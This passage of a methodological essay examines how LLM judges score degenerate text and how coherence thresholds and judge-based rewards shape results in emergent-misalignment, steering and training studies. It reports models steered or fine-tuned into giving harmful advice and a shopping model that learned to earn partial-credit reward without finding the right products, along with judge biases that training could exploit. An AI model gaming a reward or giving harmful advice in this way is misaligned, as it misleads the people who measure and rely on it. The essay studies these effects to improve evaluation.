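For 32 responses this is 8.9%. The more serious limitation is that few of the 32 can have been degenerate. Based on the judge's own flags, a sample of four responses from each version would contain only one or two derailed responses in total.

A judge can pass a null control, a test with no difference to find, because it reports too few differences in general. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) showed judges two identical copies of an answer and counted how often they preferred one. (Dark current is the signal a light sensor produces in complete darkness.) Two Qwen judges never preferred either copy in 102 pairs, so the true rate at which they do so is probably below 2.9%.

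The same judges then compared answers of different quality, using labels from an existing benchmark. Under neutral instructions, Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 82.4% of the time. Under stricter instructions, this fell to 58.8%, mostly because it declared a tie in 67 of 204 comparisons. It had passed the null control perfectly with both sets of instructions.

Usami and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical ordinary texts but picked a winner in all 80 comparisons between two blank responses. Damaged models sometimes return nothing, so a few blank responses belong in any test set.

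### Ready-made tests and generated tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, free software from Dev and colleagues, automates some of this work. It reports how often a judge's score matches the expected one on exact duplicates, paraphrases, layout changes and other edits. It also tests the whole scale by having one model write a text for each possible score and a second model check that the text deserves that score. This test needs no human ratings, but it measures agreement with another model, which may make the same mistakes as the judge.

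On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the four judges did poorly on most of the tests. After three kinds of layout change, they matched the expected score 35%, 40% and 52.5% of the time on average. But they matched it only 37.5% of the time on exact duplicates, so they may have disagreed with the expected scores from the start rather than reacted to the layout. Comparing a judge's score for the edited text with its own score for the original would show whether the layout change affected its rating.

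A fixed set of tests also can't suit every rubric, because adding relevant detail should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes a system that reads the judge's instructions and invents suitable tests. Across five kinds of judge, it produced 77 usable groups of tests, compared with 21 from the harness, and 31 of its groups found a fault, compared with 10 from the harness. For coherence, though, a larger share of the harness's usable groups found faults, three of four compared with four of eleven for SANE.

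Ludwick and Hsiao then checked whether better judges passed more of the tests. They ranked 11 models by how often each passed tests of faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source) and by how well each did on human-labelled examples. The rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for the harness, so a judge's pass rate on the harness barely predicted how well it detected unfaithful summaries. The comparison covered only one quality, with 55 usable cases from the harness and 165 from SANE, so it doesn't show that either would rank judges of degenerate text correctly.

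SANE's tests can also be lenient. One adds an insult to a neutral text and requires only that the toxicity score not fall by more than a small margin. A judge that overlooked the insult would pass. For degenerate text, a test should require the score to get worse by a stated amount.

### Should the judge have to quote its evidence?

Another option is to make each judgment easier to check. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents Rulers, a method that turns a rubric into a fixed checklist. For each item, the judge decides whether a feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program then checks the evidence against set rules, such as that a quoted passage must occur in the text.

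Requiring the judge to quote the repeated sentence would work well for loops, because a simple search could confirm that the sentence appears more than once. With filler, a search could confirm that the quoted paragraph exists, but not that it is useless.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Rulers raised agreement with human essay scores from a weighted kappa of 0.46 to 0.71. But its last stage adjusts the scores using 200 texts that people have already rated, so the full method still needs human labels. Applying the same adjustment to ordinary scores raised agreement to 0.54. Removing only the requirement to quote evidence from Rulers lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05 on the four datasets, which is within or close to the margin of error. Quotations are probably useful mainly because a researcher can check them quickly.

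In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the judge simple. They compared a single prompt containing the whole rubric with four more complicated methods on four collections of expert-graded texts. They measured error as the average distance from the expert's grade, as a share of the scale. When GPT-4o graded student essays, the error was 0.119 with the single prompt, 0.155 with the rubric split into weighted criteria, and 0.333 with automatic prompt optimisation.

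The headline improvement of 9 to 25 percentage points is less impressive than it sounds because it compares the single prompt with weaker judge models. Having a model rewrite the rubric first worked about as well on the essays but much worse on a safety benchmark. Splitting a long list of biology criteria into separate questions also helped some smaller models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155, but it raised GPT-4.1's from 0.120 to 0.144. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are now old.

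The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues also tested a checklist without the human-scored adjustment, and with GPT-4o mini it agreed with the essay scores no better than direct scoring did. The RAND researchers had tuned their weighted criteria on synthetic texts. Extra structure seems to help mainly when there are human scores to tune it with, so a researcher without them should start with one clear rubric. Asking separately about loops, nonsense and filler can still be useful for diagnosing a failure, rather than for improving the overall score.

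### What to report

Readers can judge these checks only if they know what the researcher did. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, propose 45 questions for anyone who uses an LLM judge, grouped into five cards. The questions come from a review of the literature, and no experiment has yet shown that answering them leads to better evaluations. Several would catch problems that are common with coherence scores:

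| Item from the cards | Example for a degeneration score |
|---|---|
| What do the criteria miss? | The rubric doesn't mention filler |
| Did the test set include hard cases? | Poems with refrains, blank responses and answers cut off by a length limit |
| Which prompts and models did you try? | Four prompts tried, with results for all four |
| Which version of the judge, and when? | The exact model name, the date and the temperature |
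| How did you compute the final score? | Probability-weighted average, with 14 unscoreable responses reported separately |
| Are there results besides the overall average? | Separate results for loops, nonsense and filler |

Chehbouni and colleagues also suggest starting from what a system must not do, because that is often easier to define than good performance. For example, a judge of degenerate text must not give a good score to a page of "and and and" or fail a poem because of its refrain, and both rules are easy to turn into tests.

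### A checking plan for a 0 to 10 score

Suppose a researcher wants to use a judge that scores degeneration from 0 (intact) to 10 (completely broken). In the plan below, the researcher starts with 50 varied requests and two ordinary responses to each, damages one response from each pair in several ways, and gives the judge every text with its request. The expected results are reasonable starting points, not established standards, and the researcher should write them down before running the judge. The last column shows hypothetical results for one judge.

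| Test | Texts | Expected result | Imaginary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responses | Two for each request | Averages of 0 to 2, with a difference near 0 | 0.8 and 0.9 |
| Known loops | One sentence repeated until it fills 10%, 50% or 90% of the response | A higher score at each step, and at least 8 at 90% | 2.1, 6.4, 9.3 |
| Shuffled text | Words shuffled within half of the sentences, then within all of them | A higher score at each step, and at least 8 when all are shuffled | 5.9, 9.0 |
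| On-topic padding | One, three or five paragraphs that add nothing | A rise of at most 2 after one paragraph and at least 4 after five | 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 |
| Deliberate repetition | 20 good poems, songs and language drills, with the requests that call for them | 0 to 2 | 4.7 |
| Wrong request | The same 20 texts as answers to questions about tax | At least 7 | 8.8 |
| Repeat runs | Everything above, scored a second time | Within one point for at least 95% of texts | 98% |

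The looped responses should be as long as the originals, or a judge could detect them by length alone. Shuffling words is safer than shuffling sentences, because text with reordered sentences may still make sense. Someone should also check that the padding contains no useful information. If padding raises the score, repeating the test with five useful paragraphs instead would show whether the judge is penalising filler or just length.

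Artificial loops may also differ from those that models produce. If the altered model's output is already available, the researcher can use a word count to find exact loops in it and add some to the test.

Fifty requests are manageable and enough to be informative. If the judge catches all 50 heavily looped responses, its true miss rate is probably below 5.8%. With ten texts, as in most of the harness tests, a miss rate as high as 26% would still be plausible after a perfect result. The whole plan takes 1,080 calls to the judge, far fewer than the 10,000 or more that a steering experiment might need.

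Repeat runs matter even more if the judge compares two responses instead of scoring one. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that when judges compared the same pair again, their verdict changed 13.6% of the time on average, and for 28% of the questions it changed more than 20% of the time.

The imaginary judge detects loops and nonsense well. Its scores barely change when padding is added, which fits what Doddapaneni and colleagues found with GPT-4 Turbo. It would also wrongly flag many good poems at a cutoff of 4. Its consistency across repeat runs doesn't fix either problem.

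The researcher could add two sentences to the rubric, one stating how much filler is acceptable and the other that requested repetition is not a fault. The next test should use 50 new requests and 20 new repetitive texts. If the filler scores still hardly change, the researcher can use the judge to measure looping and nonsense, but will need another method for filler.

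## What goes wrong when the score becomes a filter or a reward?

Studies of misalignment and steering often use the coherence score only to filter which responses count towards another result, such as how often a model gives harmful advice. In training, a judge's score can also serve as a reward that determines which kinds of response a model learns to write. The judge's mistakes can therefore distort the study's result or what the model learns.

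### Why exclude incoherent responses?

Suppose a researcher steers a model towards harmful advice and asks it what to do about boredom. If the steering is too strong, the model might reply, "Burn the quiet spoon, the burn is owed to Tuesday." A judge scoring harmful intent might rate this as very harmful because it mentions burning things, or as neutral because it recommends nothing anyone could do. Neither score would be good evidence of the model's values.

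The usual solution is a coherence threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) counts a response as misaligned only if a judge gives it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values and at least 50 for coherence. The rule comes from Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment. Nadaf argues that a judge checking for harmful intent may give word salad a low alignment score merely because it doesn't refuse to endorse harm. Without a threshold, the misalignment rate could rise only because the model had become less fluent.

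The threshold of 50 is a convention, and it is slightly awkward because the usual coherence prompt also uses 50 as the anchor for a rambling answer that "kind of makes sense". A judge is therefore likely to give exactly 50 quite often. An answer scored 50 passes Nadaf's threshold but fails that of Rao and colleagues, who require more than 50.

### Two rates from the same responses

Suppose a strongly steered model writes 100 responses. Thirty pass the coherence threshold, and 12 of those are misaligned. The misalignment rate is 40% among coherent responses and 12% among all responses.

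Of all responses, 12% are both coherent and harmful, which matters to someone deciding whether people can safely use the model. Among coherent responses alone, 40% are harmful, which is closer to what a researcher wants to know about the effect of steering. The first rate is the second multiplied by the share of responses that are coherent (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12).

Now suppose the judge is slightly more lenient or slightly stricter, so that ten borderline responses cross the threshold. The effect depends on how many of those ten are misaligned:

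| Responses that cross the threshold | Coherent | Coherent and misaligned | Rate among coherent | Rate among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 40% | 12% |
| Ten more pass, none misaligned | 40 | 12 | 30% | 12% |
| Ten more pass, four misaligned | 40 | 16 | 40% | 16% |
| Ten more pass, all misaligned | 40 | 22 | 55% | 22% |
| Ten fewer pass, none misaligned | 20 | 12 | 60% | 12% |
| Ten fewer pass, four misaligned | 20 | 8 | 40% | 8% |
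| Ten fewer pass, all misaligned | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2% |

Which rate is more stable depends on the borderline responses. The rate among all responses stays the same if the borderline ones are harmless, and the rate among coherent responses stays the same if the borderline ones are misaligned as often as the rest. Reporting both rates and the share of coherent responses shows readers which of the three has changed.

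Another problem with the rate among coherent responses is that those responses may not be typical. The model might stay coherent on only three of ten questions, and those could be the three most likely to get a harmful answer. The 40% would then be a poor guide to the other seven. A fairer comparison with weaker steering would use only the questions that the model answers coherently at both strengths.

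### When stronger steering seems to make a model safer

Nadaf tested whether a model internally represents a reckless author before any harmful fine-tuning. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same responses twice, once after a system prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as careful. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf extracted a few directions from these differences and added the main one to the original model's activations.

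As the steering strength rose, the share of misaligned responses went from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%. A random direction of the same size produced no misalignment. Then Nadaf went one step beyond the planned range:

| | Strongest planned steering | One step stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent responses | 98.1% | 4.7% |
| Misaligned, among all responses | 45.4% | 5.4% |
| Misaligned, among coherent responses | About 46% | 87.4% |

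Under stronger steering, the model almost stopped writing readable text, and most of the text that was still readable was harmful. At the highest strength, every coherent response was misaligned. Someone who saw only the middle row would wrongly conclude that stronger steering made the model much safer.

Combining a threshold with a rate over all responses creates the false reversal in these results, because every broken response then counts as not misaligned. The other two rows reveal the mistake. Nadaf credits the threshold with preventing the reversal, but did report coherence beside each rate and had decided before the experiment to test the trend only within the planned range.

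The figures for the stronger step are slightly inconsistent. A response must be coherent to count as misaligned, so 5.4% of responses can't be misaligned if only 4.7% are coherent. Nadaf probably averaged the 5.4% over questions and the 4.7% over individual responses. The 87.4% is also based on few responses, since the design implies about 700 at each strength, of which only about 33 would have been coherent.

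The threshold made no difference for the fine-tuned models in the same experiments. The lowest coherence score among 2,100 responses from the main misaligned model was 70. But in *Position*, almost a quarter of the fine-tuned responses on one dataset failed a threshold of 50.

Coherence scores also help check whether misalignment disappeared only because the text broke down. Nadaf removed the reckless-author directions from the model's activations throughout harmful fine-tuning, and the misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. A model that wrote only gibberish would also have scored 0.0% under this rule. But average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so broken text can't explain the result.

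### How Nadaf checked the judge

Nadaf ran three checks on the judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. First, it had to score known examples sensibly. It gave a misaligned answer 0 for alignment and 85 for coherence, and an aligned answer 95 for alignment and 98 for coherence. Second, it had to find at least 15% misalignment in a published misaligned model, and it found 24.0%. Third, it had to find almost no misalignment in the unmodified model, and it found none in 400 responses.

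These checks show that the judge could distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. But they used readable text, so they don't show that the judge would score word salad below 50, the threshold meant to catch it. Scoring a few dozen scrambled answers would have tested this.

Nadaf did catch one error that would have made every response fail the filter's threshold without any error message. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a probability-weighted score based on the first token would have turned 85 into 8. Nadaf used the whole written number instead.

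The written scores were coarse, though. Across the same 2,100 responses, the judge used only ten different alignment scores, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of the responses got either 20 or 30. Only scores below 30 count as misaligned, so the reported rate depends heavily on how often the judge gives 20 rather than 30.

Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a measure that doesn't require the model to write anything. For each question, it compares the probability that the model gives to two fixed answers of similar length:

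$$M = \log p(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{harmless answer} \mid \text{question})$$

If fine-tuning raises *M*, the harmful answer has become more likely relative to the harmless one. The two answers are the same for every version of the model, so a damaged model can't change the result by looping or rambling. However, the same judge helped select the answers, and *M* doesn't show what the model would write.

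### Did coherence scoring contribute to the "mirage"?

Rao and colleagues also question how robust findings about emergent misalignment are, but they focus mainly on the training data. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples were enough to remove most of the misalignment, and the model then seemed to resist becoming misaligned a second time.

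The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the apparent resistance disappeared, and risky advice could again make the model misaligned. They also found that sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, did not reliably coincide with it.

Coherence scoring had no demonstrated role in any of this. Rao and colleagues used it only to filter the 400 answers they collected at each checkpoint, and they did not analyse how many passed or try other thresholds. The pass count would have been useful, because a drop in coherence could also make a model look realigned. But nothing in their results suggests that this happened, and the change after they matched the lengths suggests that the data was the cause.

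Nadaf replies that Rao and colleagues generated the longer safe answers themselves, so the difference in length undermines the apparent resistance to retraining but not the original discovery of emergent misalignment. That seems right, since Rao and colleagues also observed misalignment after the first round of risky advice.

### Measures that don't depend on the judge

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used steering to push a model back towards honesty or compassion when it was given a malicious system prompt to be dishonest or dismissive. One method added the same vector at every token. Two selective methods changed a token's activations only if they fell on the wrong side of a boundary.

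Herbster and colleagues had a judge, gpt-oss-120b, rate honesty or compassion from 0 to 100 and rate coherence separately. For each method, they chose the setting with the best honesty or compassion score among those that kept average coherence at 90% or more of the normal model's level. In the honesty tests on Llama-3.3-70B, the normal model's coherence was 95, so the threshold was 85.5. Uniform steering scored 89, so it passed.

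A threshold on an average score lets through more broken responses than it seems to. If one response in ten is broken and scores 5, while the rest score 95, the average is still 86, just enough to pass. Applying a threshold to each response would exclude the broken ones, or at least let someone count them.

Choosing the best of many settings can also favour lucky scores. Herbster and colleagues tested 80 layers of Llama at five to seven strengths, or several hundred settings for each method, so a few are likely to pass the threshold or rank highest partly by chance. They found that differences between layers were large compared with the noise, which makes this less of a concern, but scoring the chosen setting on new prompts would settle whether its score was partly luck.

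They compared the judge's ratings with several other signals. One was cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, measured with the unsteered model. Another was how similar in meaning each steered response was to one from the unsteered model, measured with a program that represents sentences as vectors. Both signals pointed to similar layers to the judge's ratings. They also had the judge compare responses in pairs, but it was the same judge, so it could have repeated its own mistakes.

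Loops score well on cross-entropy, as they do on perplexity, and Herbster and colleagues measured it only on the first 50 tokens, so it could not detect damage that began later. Response length was a better sign of damage. Under strong uniform steering towards compassion, the average response grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, just below the limit of 1,024. Most of those responses must have reached or nearly reached the limit, which often happens when a model can't stop.

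The clearest disagreement with the judge came from longer conversations. Herbster and colleagues ran 20 five-turn conversations about honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations about compassion, and counted how much of each reply had appeared in earlier ones. One of their measures was the share of a reply's distinct four-word sequences that the model had already used. Suppose its first reply is "I am sorry that you feel alone tonight" and its second is "I am sorry that you lost your job". The second contains five such sequences, and two of them ("I am sorry that" and "am sorry that you") appeared in the first, so the repetition rate is 40%.

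In the honesty conversations, judged coherence stayed close to normal for all three steering methods, so a coherence threshold would have passed them all. But uniform steering produced the most repetition, while one of the selective methods stayed close to the normal model. The judge's rubric covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance, and a reply can do well on all of these while saying much the same as the previous one. In the compassion conversations, coherence under uniform steering did decline over the ten turns, so the scores reflected some of the damage there.

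Some repetition is normal in a long conversation, especially when a user keeps asking about the same mistake. Herbster and colleagues therefore also measured repetition in unsteered conversations. The difference between the steered and unsteered rates matters more than the steered rate alone.

### What can happen without a threshold

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes inside a model. Two Llama models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions with written reasoning, under 14 different requests. GPT-4o mini rated the coherence of the reasoning on a five-point scale and also rated how well it showed the requested behaviour. For comparison, Sprejer and colleagues simply put the same requests in the prompt:

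| | Llama 8B, prompt | Llama 8B, Auto Steer | Llama 70B, prompt | Llama 70B, Auto Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.62 | 2.24 | 4.94 | 3.89 |
| Requested behaviour | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| Correct answers | 66.2% | 46.3% | 86.9% | 73.4% |

The exam results partly confirm the judge's coherence ratings. Responses scoring near 1 for coherence were correct only 30–35% of the time, not much better than guessing among four options. Those scoring 5 were correct 70–90% of the time. Across individual responses, the correlation between coherence and accuracy was about 0.30. Some of this correlation came from the grading rule, because a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong, and incoherent responses often lacked one.

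These results are also a good reason to use coherence thresholds. When Sprejer and colleagues used Auto Steer to make the smaller model humorous, the text barely made sense, with an average coherence of 1.4. Yet for humour and similar requests, Auto Steer typically raised the behaviour score from about 1 to between 4 and 5, so the steering would look very successful if judged by behaviour alone. A misalignment score could be misleading in the same way.

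An imperfect threshold is often better than none. In the example with 100 responses, suppose a judge of harmful intent wrongly labels 20 of the 70 broken ones as misaligned. Without a threshold, the misalignment rate would be 32% instead of 12%, whereas moving ten borderline responses across the threshold changed the rate by at most 10 percentage points.

Researchers can also check whether the exact threshold matters by calculating the result at 30, 50 and 70, which requires no extra calls to the judge. If the conclusion is the same each time, it doesn't depend on how the judge treats a few rambling answers.

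### When a model trains on the judge's mistakes

A filter only removes responses that a model has already written, but a reward changes what the model writes next. During part of its training, the shopping model in *ShopX* wrote 16 responses to each general prompt. From the judge's general scores, which include a penalty for degeneration, the training program calculated

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

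where *r* is a response's score divided by ten and std is the standard deviation of *r* for that prompt. Training makes responses with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely.

This formula can turn a small judging error into a strong training signal. Suppose four responses score 7, 7, 7 and 8. The values of *A* are −0.58 for each of the first three and 1.73 for the last, the same as for scores of 1, 1, 1 and 9. If the first four responses were equally good and the 8 was a mistake, training would still favour the last one as strongly as if it were eight points better.

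Random slips partly cancel out over many prompts, because they favour different kinds of response each time. A consistent error keeps pushing in the same direction. Suppose a judge gives plain answers the 7 they deserve but gives padded answers an 8 when they deserve a 5. At first, only 2% of the model's answers are padded. If each round of training doubles the odds of a padded answer, this happens:

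| Rounds of training | Padded answers | Average score from the judge | Average score deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 7.02 | 6.96 |
| 4 | 25% | 7.25 | 6.51 |
| 8 | 84% | 7.84 | 5.32 |

Before training, the judge's error changed the average by only 0.06 points, so a researcher measuring the model could reasonably ignore it. After eight rounds, the error was 2.52 points, and the judge's scores had risen steadily while the answers got worse.

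Soumik's experiment with padded answers showed that some judges have this kind of bias. The ShopX judge may be less vulnerable, because its prompt warns against rewarding length and includes a reference answer. The training also used a second signal that pulled general answers towards those of the original Qwen3 model, which should limit how much the judge could distort them. General prompts made up only a fifth of the training run, which was short at 200 steps.

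Training on a single score also gives the same reward to a response that got a 4 for repetition and one that got a 4 for a wrong conclusion. If all 16 responses get a 4, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from the judge about which fault to fix.

### What the ShopX experiments found

The ShopX developers trained versions of their 8B model with and without the judge's reward. They also tried a separate reward for ranking products in the right order. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions, and CMMLU tests general knowledge in Chinese:

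| Rewards used in training | IFEval | CMMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| Judge | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Ranking | 75.6 | 73.0 |
| Judge and ranking | 76.0 | 73.7 |

By itself, the judge's reward raised the IFEval score by 1.7 points and lowered the CMMLU score by 0.9. Adding it to the ranking reward raised the scores by 0.4 and 0.7. These effects are small and inconsistent. More importantly for degenerate text, the developers did not test the reward without its degeneration clause, and none of these comparisons measured repetition, so the experiments don't show whether the clause prevented loops.

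A different reward in the same project did go wrong. The developers first rewarded the model only when it found the exact product a user wanted, but most attempts earned nothing. They then gave partial credit for similar products. The model got better at earning this credit, but not at finding the right products in later tests. The reward came mainly from product codes and catalogue data rather than a judge's rating of text, so this result is only indirect evidence about coherence scores.

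For responses that recommend products, the developers didn't leave repetition entirely to a judge. A program counted duplicate product codes and multiplied the reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5n}$$

where *n* is the number of duplicates, so two duplicates halved the reward. A similar penalty for repeated word sequences could discourage exact loops in general answers. But the model might then learn to repeat its ideas in new words, which neither the penalty nor the judge would reliably catch. To find out, the developers would need to test the trained model with a measure that had no part in its training, such as a different judge or human readers.
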